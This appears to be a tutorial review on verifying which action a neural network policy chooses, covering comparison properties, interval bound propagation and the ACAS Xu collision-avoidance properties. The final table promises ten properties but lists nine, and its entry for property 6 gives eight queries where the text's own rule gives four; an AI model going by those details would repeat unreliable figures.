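# Verifying which action a neural network policy chooses: properties that compare several outputs

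## Policy networks, action choice and what a verifier proves

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a chosen set. For a network that controls an agent, such as a robot or an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, the behaviour that matters is often a choice among a few actions, such as turning left, turning right or carrying on. The aim is then to prove that the agent always takes, or never takes, a given action over a whole region of inputs. Running the network on samples cannot prove this, because the inputs are real numbers. A region normally contains infinitely many of them, and a fault can lie between two samples however close they are.

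### From scores to a choice

Many such networks come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) defines the value of an action in a state as the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then follows its policy (its rule for choosing actions). An agent with good estimates of these values can choose the action with the largest value. If it does this in every state, it follows the *greedy policy*.

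For a small problem, a table can hold the estimates. Chess has roughly $10^{120}$ states by Landers and Doryab's figure, so it needs a method that generalises, such as a deep Q-network. This neural network takes the state as input and has one output node per action, so a single pass gives the estimates for all the actions. Suppose the outputs for forward, left and right are 4.1, 3.8 and −2.0. The agent goes forward because that output is the largest. Adding 100 to all three outputs would not change its choice, but adding 0.4 to the output for left alone would make it turn left.

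Other networks do not estimate returns at all. Their outputs are logits, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe as raw unnormalised predictions. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A larger logit always gives a larger probability, so the most probable action is simply the one with the highest logit, and anyone reasoning about that choice can ignore the softmax. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, describe policies of this sort, where the agent takes the action with the highest probability. (An agent that draws its action at random from the distribution poses a different problem.)

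A *policy network* maps an observed state to one score per available action. The *score* of action $i$, written $y_i$, is the value of one output node and may represent an estimated return, a logit or a cost. In other control networks, an output may be a command, such as a motor speed. The number itself is then the action, and the aim is to limit its range. A greedy policy's choice depends only on the order of the scores. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) argue in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* that verification of a decision-making network should therefore check whether one output is lower or higher than another, since the absolute values are of no interest.

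### Regions, properties and verdicts

An *input region* is the set of inputs that a claim covers. It is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. For example, a box might limit obstacle distance to between 0.2 and 0.3 metres and speed to between 0 and 1 metre per second. A box can also describe sensor noise. If each reading may be off by at most $\epsilon$, the readings that could arise from one true state form a box around it.

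A *property* is a claim about the outputs over such a region. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give the general form. With $f$ for the network, $\mathcal{X}$ for the input region and $\mathcal{Y}$ for the set of acceptable outputs, the claim is

$$x \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives a typical example. A robot can go forward, left or right, and there is an obstacle ahead. The region is a small box around the sensor readings for that situation. The property is that, at every input in the box, the higher of the left and right scores exceeds the forward score. This is a *comparison property* because it concerns the order of the scores at each input. A *single-output property* would instead keep one score within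 fixed limits, for example by requiring that the forward score never exceed zero.

A *counterexample* is a specific input in the region for which the property fails. For the robot, it is one set of sensor readings, within the noise limits, for which forward gets the best score. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, which is a practical advantage over proofs. The field's annual competition relies on this in its rules. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two tools disagree, the judges accept a claimed violation only if the tool claiming it provides a valid counterexample.

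A verifier, meaning a program that attempts to settle a property, can end in three ways:

- *Proved*: the property holds at every input in the region. The robot never goes forward anywhere in the box.
- *Refuted*: the verifier has found a counterexample. Here is a reading on which the robot drives into the obstacle.
- *Undecided*: the verifier has established neither. It ran out of time, or its estimates were too coarse.

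The third verdict, undecided, describes the verifier and carries no information about the network, so it should not count even slightly against the network. The competition accordingly awards a verifier 10 points for a correct proof or refutation and none for an undecided instance, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

A verifier is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "undecided" is sound. A verifier is *complete* if it always ends with "proved" or "refuted". Completeness is useful only together with soundness. For example, a program that tries a thousand random inputs and reports "proved" when none of them fails always gives an answer, but it is not sound, because an untested input might fail.

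Definitions of soundness and completeness differ slightly in how they treat false alarms. Liu and colleagues treat a report of a nonexistent violation as a failure of completeness, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples as well as valid proofs. In practice the difference is mostly one of terminology, because a tool can check each candidate counterexample by running the network on it before reporting it.

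The labels SAT ("satisfiable") and UNSAT ("unsatisfiable"), which many papers print in their results, are even more confusing because papers use them in opposite ways. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) ask their solver whether any input violates the property, so SAT means that the solver found a counterexample and UNSAT means that the property holds. The competition follows the same convention. Mazouni and colleagues instead use SAT when the policy always satisfies the specification and UNSAT when there is a counterexample. A reader who assumes the wrong convention will mistake failures for proofs. Using the words "proved" and "refuted" avoids the problem.

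### How limits pass through a layer

To prove anything about a network's outputs, a verifier has to follow a whole region through the network's arithmetic. Each node in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. The most common one in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

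A ReLU node is *active* when its input is positive, and it passes that value through unchanged. When the input is negative, the node outputs zero and is *inactive*. If we knew the state of every ReLU node, the network would reduce to a single linear function, which is easy to reason about. But the states can change from one input to the next, and $n$ nodes have up to $2^n$ combinations of states. Katz and colleagues prove that deciding such properties for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

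*Interval bound propagation* is the cheapest way around this. It computes a guaranteed lower and upper limit for each node, layer by layer, starting from the limits on the inputs. Take two inputs, $x_1$ between 0 and 2 and $x_2$ between 1 and 3, and a layer of three ReLU nodes:

| Node | Weighted sum | Limits before ReLU | Limits after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | $2x_1 - x_2 + 1$ | −2 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
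| $h_2$ | $-x_1 - x_2$ | −5 to −1 | 0 to 0 |
| $h_3$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |

The lower limit of a sum uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. For $h_1$ that gives $2 \cdot 0 - 3 + 1 = -2$. Swapping the ends gives the upper limit, $2 \cdot 2 - 1 + 1 = 4$. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two limits gives the limits of the result. The table also shows that $h_2$ is inactive and $h_3$ is active throughout the region, so only the state of $h_1$ is undetermined.

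Gowal and colleagues do the same calculation with centres and radii, which suits a computer better. The inputs have centres 1 and 2, and both have radius 1. The centre of $h_1$ before the ReLU is $2 \cdot 1 - 2 + 1 = 1$. Its radius uses the absolute values of the weights and is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 3$. This gives 1 ± 3, or −2 to 4 again. The whole method takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

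Now add one output node, $y = h_1 - h_3$. Its lower limit is $0 - 5 = -5$ and its upper limit is $4 - 1 = 3$. Three single-output properties on this node produce all three verdicts:

- "$y$ is never above 4" is proved, since the upper limit is 3.
- "$y$ is never above 0" is refuted, though not by the limits. Trying the corner $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$ gives $h_1 = 4$, $h_3 = 3$ and $y = 1$.
- "$y$ is never above 2" is undecided. The property is in fact true, because the largest value $y$ reaches in the region is 1, but an upper limit of 3 cannot show it.

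The gap between 1 and 3 arises because no input can produce 3. That would require $h_1 = 4$, which needs $x_1 = 2$, and $h_3 = 1$, which needs $x_1 = 0$. Interval arithmetic keeps each node's limits but discards the dependencies between nodes, which is why Landers and Doryab class it as "non-relational". The limits are never too narrow, so the method is sound, but they are often too wide, which makes it incomplete. Losing the dependencies is especially awkward for comparison properties, because a policy network's scores depend on the same inputs and usually on the same hidden nodes, and their separate intervals often overlap.

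### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard example in this field is a set of networks for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft of a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains where the scores come from. The designers treated collision avoidance as a sequential decision problem and solved it by dynamic programming, which produced a table with a score for each advisory in each of millions of discrete states. Even after it was thinned by a factor of 180, the table took over 2 gigabytes. Certified avionics hardware is old and expensive to replace, and a table under 120 megabytes would have been acceptable. A neural network that approximates the table needs only a few megabytes.

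To compress the table, Julian and colleagues first trained a network to minimise the squared error between its scores and the table's. The scores were accurate, but in many states the best and second-best advisories have such close scores that a small error swaps them, and the network then chooses the wrong advisory. Where the table called for a turn, the network gave the same advisory only 72–74% of the time. Agreement rose to 90–94% with a modified error measure that more heavily penalised mistakes that lowered the best advisory's score or raised the others'.

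The version that Katz and colleagues verified, and that most later papers use, consists of 45 separate networks. Seven quantities describe an encounter between the aircraft itself (the "ownship") and an intruder. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, take only five and nine fixed values, and there is one network for each of the 45 combinations. The other five are the inputs to every network:

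- the distance to the intruder
- the angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed

Each network has 300 ReLU nodes in six hidden layers and five outputs, one per advisory: clear-of-conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3.0. The networks are small by modern standards, but the 2026 competition still included the benchmark, with ten properties that make 186 instances across the 45 networks.

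Papers differ on whether the best action has the lowest or highest score, which often causes confusion. In the networks that Katz and colleagues describe, the *lowest* score marks the best advisory, while Julian and colleagues use the *highest* score for the same decision. The two conventions are equivalent because multiplying every score by −1 reverses their order. For example, scores of 3, 7 and 5 become −3, −7 and −5, and the first action is chosen either way. To make this change in the network, the user flips the sign of each weight and constant in the final linear layer. Bounds on the scores change too, so a score between 2 and 6 becomes one between −6 and −2. Any method for proving that an action has the highest score therefore also works for the lowest, provided the user flips every inequality.

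For example, one property from Katz and colleagues covers an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost exactly towards the ownship. The ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960, so the horizontal gap closes in under a second. The property requires that the network never advise clear-of-conflict under these conditions. To prove this, a verifier must show that for every input in these ranges, at least one of the four turn advisories has a lower score than clear-of-conflict. It need not be the same turn for every input.

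## Why bounds on single outputs do not show which action is chosen

Many early verification tools bounded one output at a time. In their 2020 paper, Corsi and colleagues set the single-output form of a property beside the comparison form. Both start from a box of inputs. The single-output form is

$$x_0 \in [a_0, b_0] \wedge \dots \wedge x_n \in [a_n, b_n] \;\Rightarrow\; y_j \in [c, d],$$

and the comparison form has a different conclusion:

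$$x_0 \in [a_0, b_0] \wedge \dots \wedge x_n \in [a_n, b_n] \;\Rightarrow\; y_j > y_i.$$

A year later, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli illustrated a property that compares outputs in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a drone that can turn left or right. If there is an obstacle within 0.07 metres on the right and the other directions are clear, the property requires the score for left to be higher than the score for right.

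No fixed limits on the score for right can express the requirement that the drone not turn right into an obstacle. Suppose a verifier proves that this score never exceeds 0. At some reading the scores might be −1 for right and −3 for left, and the drone would then turn into the obstacle even though the proof is correct. A high score for right is not necessarily dangerous either, since the drone does not turn right when right scores 50 and left scores 60.

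### The interval order test

Limits on single scores can still settle a comparison if they are far enough apart. The test that Corsi and colleagues use comes from Ramon Moore's work on interval arithmetic in the 1960s. If $y_0$ stays within $[l_0, u_0]$ and $y_1$ stays within $[l_1, u_1]$, then

$$u_1 < l_0 \;\Rightarrow\; y_0 > y_1 \text{ at every input in the region.}$$

If instead $u_0 < l_1$, then $y_1$ is higher than $y_0$ everywhere, so the property $y_0 > y_1$ is false. In all other cases the test is inconclusive. The test stays sound when the bounds are too wide, as they usually are after interval bound propagation, because the true scores still lie inside them.

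The test extends easily to more than two actions. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, give an example with five outputs:

| Action | Limits on its score | Can it have the highest score? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.6 to 3.2 | no |
| 2 | 3.5 to 15.5 | possibly |
| 3 | 3.4 to 6.7 | possibly |
| 4 | −11 to −0.5 | no |
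| 5 | 3.2 to 18.2 | possibly |

Action 2 always scores at least 3.5 in this region, and actions 1 and 4 always score less than that, so the network never chooses 1 or 4 here. The other three remain candidates. The network may never choose some of them either, but the bounds cannot show which.

The test also cannot detect a network that chooses the wrong action in only part of the region. In such a network, $y_0$ is higher at some inputs and $y_1$ at others. Disjoint intervals would mean that one score is higher everywhere, so the intervals must overlap and the result is always undecided.

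### Exact intervals that overlap

It is tempting to blame overlaps on imprecise limits, but a very small network shows that this is not the whole story. It has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden nodes and two scores:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

$$y_0 = 2h_1 + h_2 + 0.5, \qquad y_1 = h_1 + h_2.$$

| $x$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y_0$ | $y_1$ | $y_0 - y_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
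| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Over the whole region, $y_0$ ranges over exactly $[0.5, 2.5]$ and $y_1$ over exactly $[0, 1]$. These intervals overlap between 0.5 and 1, so the test is inconclusive. But $y_0 - y_1 = h_1 + 0.5$, and $h_1$ is never negative, so $y_0$ exceeds $y_1$ by at least 0.5 at every input.

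Interval bound propagation gives looser bounds here, $[0.5, 3.5]$ and $[0, 2]$, because it allows $h_1$ and $h_2$ to equal 1 at the same time. A better method could tighten these to the exact ranges, but the test would still fail. Corsi and colleagues illustrate the same situation with two curves in both of their papers. Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, encountered it while verifying a controller for a surgical robot. They describe a case where one score is lower than another throughout the region, but the test cannot confirm this even with exact bounds on both.

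The trouble is that the test compares scores from different inputs. The lowest value of $y_0$ occurs at $x = 0$, while the highest value of $y_1$ occurs at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. With exact ranges, the test passes only if

$$y_0(x) > y_1(x') \text{ for all } x \text{ and } x' \text{ in the region.}$$

The agent only compares scores at the same input, so the property requires this only for $x = x'$. The two ranges form a rectangle of score pairs. At the corner $y_0 = 0.5$, $y_1 = 1$, the agent would choose action 1, but no input produces that pair. The pairs that occur lie on two line segments, both well away from that corner.

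Over-approximation, meaning limits that are wider than the true ranges, often contributes to overlapping intervals but plays no role here. The 2025 paper by Marzari and colleagues gives it as the cause. The obstacle is the use of separate intervals, so Mazouni and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the usual definition of safety properties does not allow the verification of policy networks. Katz and colleagues were already checking comparisons between ACAS Xu scores in 2017, with a solver that handles all the outputs together. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues notes that VNN-LIB, a standard specification language, can express requirements on the ranking of actions, so off-the-shelf verifiers can check them directly. A tool that accepts only single-output properties needs a modified network, for instance one with an extra output node for the margin $y_0 - y_1$.

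### Why an overlap is not evidence of a fault

Now replace the first score in the example with

$$y_0^* = 2.5 - 2h_1 - 2h_2$$

and leave $y_1$ alone. The exact ranges are again $[0.5, 2.5]$ and $[0, 1]$. But at $x = 1$ the scores are now 0.5 and 1, so the agent chooses action 1. It does so whenever $x$ is more than 5/6 away from zero, which is a sixth of the region. The two networks have identical intervals, and the property $y_0 > y_1$ is true of one and false of the other. No rule that looks only at the intervals can be right about both.

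This also rules out more sophisticated ways of ranking intervals. Karmakar and Bhunia (2012), in *A Comparative Study of Different Order Relations of Intervals*, review eleven proposals and note that Moore's order ranks only intervals that do not overlap. Several later proposals also rank overlapping intervals, one of them by comparing midpoints. Comparing midpoints is reasonable for someone who must choose between two uncertain profits and can accept a good guess, but it would be unsound for a verifier. The midpoints are 1.5 and 0.5 in both networks, so the rule would select $y_0$ in both, which is wrong for the second network.

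An overlap should therefore lead to further checking, which may find a fault or rule one out. In another example from their 2025 paper, Marzari and colleagues got an interval of 0 to 3 for an acceptable output and 0 to 2.7 for an unacceptable one. This overlap left open whether the unacceptable output could win. They then ran a separate verification tool, which found an input where it does, and that input is the evidence of a fault.

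*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) deals with a related ambiguity when estimating the risk of a sequence of decisions. The method divides the state space into cells and uses a verifier to list the actions the network could take in each one. If a cell has several possible actions, the method assumes that any of them could occur at any point in the cell. This assumption is cautious, so the paper counts it as a source of error in the estimated probability.

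### Adding the same amount to every score

The overlap can also be arbitrarily large without any change in behaviour. Let $g$ be any function of the input, and add it to every score:

$$y'_i(x) = y_i(x) + g(x).$$

For any two actions, $g(x)$ cancels:

$$y'_j(x) - y'_i(x) = y_j(x) - y_i(x).$$

The order of the scores is the same as before at every input, including any ties, so the greedy policy makes the same choices.

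The intervals do change. Let $g = K g_0$, where $K$ is a positive number and $g_0$ has its maximum over the region at $p$ and its minimum at $q$. Suppose these differ by $w > 0$. The new upper limit $u'_i$ is at least the new score of action $i$ at $p$, and the new lower limit $l'_j$ is at most the new score of action $j$ at $q$. Subtracting gives

$$u'_i - l'_j \;\geq\; K w + y_i(p) - y_j(q).$$

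Only the first term on the right depends on $K$, and it grows without limit. For $i = j$, each interval therefore becomes arbitrarily wide. For $i \neq j$, every pair of intervals eventually overlaps, even if the two were disjoint at first. So for any policy network that passes the interval order test on a region, there is another that makes the same choices and fails it.

In the example network, adding $100x$ to both scores changes only the output weights, because $x = h_1 - h_2$:

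$$y'_0 = 102h_1 - 99h_2 + 0.5, \qquad y'_1 = 101h_1 - 99h_2.$$

The exact output ranges for the two actions are now $[-98.5, 102.5]$ and $[-99, 101]$. Action 0's output is still higher by at least 0.5 at every input, but the ranges overlap almost entirely, so they do not show which action is chosen.

Such shifts also occur in ordinary reinforcement learning. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two learners that estimate action values. One receives extra rewards designed to guide it towards good states. The other does not, but starts with all its values in each state $s$ raised by $\Phi(s)$. After the same experiences, their estimates differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$ in every state. Wiewiora proves that both learners choose the same actions under a greedy rule and have the same action probabilities under softmax sampling, which depends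 only on differences between the values.

In trained networks, the part that the scores share can be much larger than the differences between them. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports that, for an agent trained on the Atari game Seaquest, the average value of a state was about 15, while the best action beat the second best by an average of roughly 0.04. If the gap were 0.04 throughout a region, the intervals for the top two scores would overlap as soon as the best score varied by 0.04, less than 0.3% of 15. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) explains that each action value represents an entire return, and that the values of different actions in a state tend to be correlated.

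Some architectures compute the part shared by all the scores separately, which makes verification easier. The dueling network of Wang and colleagues computes one value for the state and an "advantage" for each action, then combines them into scores. The state value is common to all the scores, so the advantages alone determine the choice. Nagarajan and colleagues add a final layer that adds a multiple of the mean of its inputs to each input. With a multiple of 2, for example, it turns 3 and 1 into 7 and 5. A verifier can drop that layer and work with 3 and 1. The bounds on the remaining numbers may still overlap, since the advantages also depend on a common input. Subtracting one of the scores from all of them is more reliable. In the example network, subtracting $y_1$ leaves 0 for action 1 and an interval of $[0.5, 1.5]$ for action 0, which amounts to bounding the margin.

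### When single-output bounds are enough

Disjoint intervals prove which action the network chooses. They are more likely in a small region, where each score varies less, so Corsi and colleagues' tool ProVe splits the region into smaller boxes. The intervals also do not have to identify a single action. In the five-action table, if actions 2, 3 and 5 are all harmless, it does not matter which of them the network chooses.

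Marzari and colleagues build their 2025 method on this idea and test it on 50 instances from CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. At the larger of two noise levels, the verifier timed out on 12 instances when it had to establish the exact class, but on only 4 when confusing one animal with another, or one vehicle with another, was acceptable. The second guarantee is weaker, and whether it is good enough depends on what the agent does with the answer.

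Probabilities are another exception. If the outputs are softmax probabilities and one action's probability is above 0.5 throughout the region, the policy always chooses that action, because the others share less than 0.5. With $n$ actions, the policy never chooses one whose probability stays below $1/n$, because some other action must be above $1/n$. These bounds are informative because each softmax probability depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit does not change it. A probability between $1/n$ and 0.5 does not determine whether the action is chosen. With three actions, for example, an action with probability 0.4 is chosen if the other two have 0.3 each, but not if one of them has 0.5.

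Some requirements are thresholds on a single output. The first ACAS Xu property of Katz and colleagues concerns an intruder that is distant and much slower than the ownship. *SpecRepair* (2021) states the property as a clear-of-conflict score of at most 1,500, which bounds on that one output can prove. The proof would not show that the network advises clear-of-conflict, because these networks choose the action with the lowest score. A clear-of-conflict score of 1,400 satisfies the property, but the network would not advise clear-of-conflict if weak left scored 20. The property is unusual in being a threshold. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) lists it first among its ACAS Xu properties, and the next eleven all compare scores.

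Single-output bounds suit control networks whose output is itself the command. For example, Marzari and colleagues' 2025 robot experiments used limits on linear and angular velocity. The only difficulty is that the computed range may be wider than the true range. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) studies robot policies that act on camera images, and compares the computed range with the widest range found by a deliberate search for extreme outputs. For policies trained with the paper's own method, the computed range was typically about 16 times as wide as the range found by search. The true range lies between the two, so tighter bounds could still help a good deal.

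## Writing "always choose" and "never choose" as formulas

Before a verifier can check that a drone never turns into an obstacle, someone has to write the claim as inequalities between scores. The translation is short but easy to get wrong, and a mistake can cause a false alarm or, worse, a false proof.

Take a policy network with $k$ actions and an input region $\mathcal{X}$, and suppose that the highest score wins. A *pairwise preference* puts action $j$ above action $i$ at every input:

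$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \; y_j(x) > y_i(x).$$

This shows that the network never chooses $i$, since $j$ always beats it. With three or more actions, it does not show that the network chooses $j$, because a third action may beat both.

An *always-choose property* puts action $i$ above every rival:

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X} \;\; \forall j \neq i: \; y_i(x) > y_j(x).$$

A *never-choose property* needs only one rival to beat action $i$ at each input:

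$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X} \;\; \exists j \neq i: \; y_j(x) > y_i(x).$$

Often several actions are acceptable. If $A$ is the set of allowed actions, the requirement is that the best allowed action beats everything outside the set:

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \; \max_{a \in A} y_a(x) > \max_{b \notin A} y_b(x).$$

This *allowed-set property* covers both previous forms. It means "always choose $i$" if $A$ contains only action $i$, and "never choose $i$" if $A$ contains every action except $i$. For networks that choose the lowest-scoring action, such as those in ACAS Xu, the inequalities flip and each maximum becomes a minimum. All the inequalities here are strict, so a tie counts as a failure.

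### Turning a property into a search

Most constraint solvers search for a single input that meets a list of conditions and cannot handle "for every input" directly. To prove a property with such a solver, the user describes a violation, and the solver must show that none exists. The user writes this violation by negating the formula, which swaps "for every" with "there is" and turns $>$ into $\leq$.

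An always-choose property fails if some rival at least equals action $i$ somewhere:

$$\exists x \in \mathcal{X} \;\; \exists j \neq i: \; y_j(x) \geq y_i(x).$$

A never-choose property fails if action $i$ at least equals all its rivals at the same input:

$$\exists x \in \mathcal{X} \;\; \forall j \neq i: \; y_i(x) \geq y_j(x).$$

Always-choose and never-choose properties can take different numbers of queries to check. *Verifying a specification*, from the documentation for Vehicle, a tool that checks networks against high-level specifications, explains that a verifier looks for inputs that satisfy all the constraints in a query at once. Many verifiers do not accept "or" in a query. The $k-1$ inequalities of a never-choose violation must all hold, so they fit into one query. An always-choose violation needs only one of its $k-1$ inequalities to hold, so with these verifiers the user has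 to run a separate query for each rival.

| Property | Number of queries | Score inequalities in each query |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer $j$ to $i$ | 1 | 1 |
| Always choose $i$ | $k-1$ | 1 |
| Never choose $i$ | 1 | $k-1$ |
| Choose within a set of $m$ actions | $k-m$ | $m$ |

The allowed-set row has one query for each forbidden action, in which that action's output must be greater than or equal to the output of each of the $m$ allowed actions. With five actions, two of them allowed, there are three queries with two inequalities each.

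When a property needs several queries, a solution to any one of them refutes the property. To prove it, the solver must show that none of them has a solution. If one query times out and the others have no solution, the property is undecided.

There is also a way to fold a whole property into one number. *SpecRepair*, which retrains networks to remove violations, writes each property with "and" and "or", then replaces "and" with a minimum and "or" with a maximum. For "never choose $i$" this gives

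$$s(x) = \max_{j \neq i} \big( y_j(x) - y_i(x) \big),$$

and for "always choose $i$"

$$s(x) = \min_{j \neq i} \big( y_i(x) - y_j(x) \big).$$

A negative $s$ means that the property fails at $x$, and zero means a tie. An ordinary optimisation program can search for counterexamples by minimising $s$. This search is fast but may miss a violation, so SpecRepair still runs a verifier at the end.

### The order of "for every" and "there is"

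The never-choose formula lets the winning rival change from input to input. Suppose that a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and three scores:

$$y_0 = -0.1, \qquad y_1 = x, \qquad y_2 = -x.$$

| $x$ | $y_0$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

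The larger of $x$ and $-x$ is never below zero, so the network never chooses action 0. But neither of the other actions outscores action 0 for every $x$. Action 1 scores lower than action 0 when $x < -0.1$, and action 2 scores lower when $x > 0.1$.

Now swap the two quantifiers:

$$\exists j \neq 0 \;\; \forall x \in \mathcal{X}: \; y_j(x) > y_0(x).$$

This swapped formula requires a single action that beats action 0 over the whole region, and it is false here. Proving it would still prove that the network never chooses action 0, but a counterexample to it doesn't show that the network ever does. A user who checks the two pairwise preferences separately might get $x = -0.5$ as a counterexample to the first and $x = 0.5$ as a counterexample to the second. Both counterexamples are correct, but the network takes action 2 at $x = -0.5$ and action 1 at $x = 0.5$, both of which are allowed.

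The right query requires both inequalities at once, so the solver looks for an $x$ with $-0.1 \geq x$ and $-0.1 \geq -x$. The first holds only when $x \leq -0.1$, and the second only when $x \geq 0.1$. No input satisfies both, which proves the property.

Joining inequalities with "and" where the negation needs "or" is more dangerous. Suppose the claim is that the same network always chooses action 1 on the smaller region from −0.05 to 1. This is false, because at $x = -0.05$ the scores are −0.1, −0.05 and 0.05, so the network chooses action 2. A user who wrongly puts both rivals into one query makes the solver look for an input where $y_0 \geq y_1$ and $y_2 \geq y_1$. The first condition needs $x \leq -0.1$, which lies outside the region, so the solver finds nothing and the user believes the claim. The solver has shown only that action 1 never has the lowest score.

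The user can detect the false alarm by running the network on any reported counterexample. The false proof comes with no input to test, so the user has to find the mistake by reading the query.

### Wordings that change the claim

The same slips occur in published descriptions. In their 2021 paper, Corsi and colleagues describe the never-choose condition in two ways. When they explain their tool ProVe, they check whether one output is "strictly lower than the others" and conclude that the network never selects that action. In their robot arm experiments, the score of a forbidden rotation has to be "lower than at least one of the others".

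With two actions these conditions are the same, but they differ greatly for the arm's network, which has 12 outputs, one for each direction in which each of its six joints can turn. When a joint is at its left limit, the arm must not rotate it further left. Read literally, "lower than the others" requires that rotation to score lowest of all 12 actions. If it scores 3, another rotation scores 8 and the other ten score 0, the arm safely chooses the rotation that scores 8, but the network fails this test. The right condition is "lower than at least one of the others", provided that the higher-scoring action may differ between inputs. The English wording is ambiguous about this proviso, but the formula makes it explicit.

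Corsi and colleagues also introduce the single inequality $y_j > y_i$ to ensure that action $j$ is always preferred over the others. It compares $j$ with only one other action, so a network with $k$ actions needs $k-1$ such inequalities.

Everyday wording can also obscure how many actions a rule forbids. One of the aircraft properties is that the network never advises a left turn when an intruder is close on the left. ACAS Xu has two left turns, weak and strong, so this is an allowed-set property with three permitted advisories. Proving only that the network never advises a weak left would not be enough, because it could still advise a strong left.

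It is just as easy to lose a negation. For the robot with an obstacle ahead, the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues correctly writes the safe condition as $\max(y_1, y_2) > y_0$, where $y_0$ is the forward score, and labels it $\mathcal{Y}$. Elsewhere in the survey, $\mathcal{Y}$ stands for the *unsafe* outputs, and a policy violates the property if any input leads to an output in $\mathcal{Y}$. Anyone who combined the two literally would reject a robot that turns away from the obstacle and accept one that drives forward at every input. The surrounding text makes the intent clear, but a solver works only from the formula, so it should be given the unsafe condition and search for an input where $y_0 \geq y_1$ and $y_0 \geq y_2$. Liu and colleagues use $\mathcal{Y}$ for the acceptable outputs, so readers have to check in each paper whether the letter means the acceptable or the unsafe outputs.

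### The ten ACAS Xu properties

The ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the ACAS Xu networks in 2017 include all the forms above except a bare pairwise preference. The networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, and the query counts in this table come from applying the earlier rules to five advisories.

| No. | Requirement | Form | Queries × inequalities | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
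| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: clear-of-conflict scores at most 1,500 | threshold | 1 × 1 | proved on 41 networks, undecided on 4 |
| 2 | Same encounters: clear-of-conflict never has the highest score | never the worst | 1 × 4 | proved on 1, refuted on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: never clear-of-conflict | never-choose | 1 × 4 | proved on 42 |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away but slower: never clear-of-conflict | never-choose | 1 × 4 | proved on 42 |
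| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | always-choose | 4 × 1 | proved on 1 |
| 6 | Intruder far away: clear-of-conflict | always-choose | 8 × 1 | proved on 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | allowed set of 3 | 2 × 3 | undecided on 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: clear-of-conflict or weak left | allowed set of 2 | 3 × 2 | refuted on 1 |
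| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | always-choose | 4 × 1 | proved on 1 |
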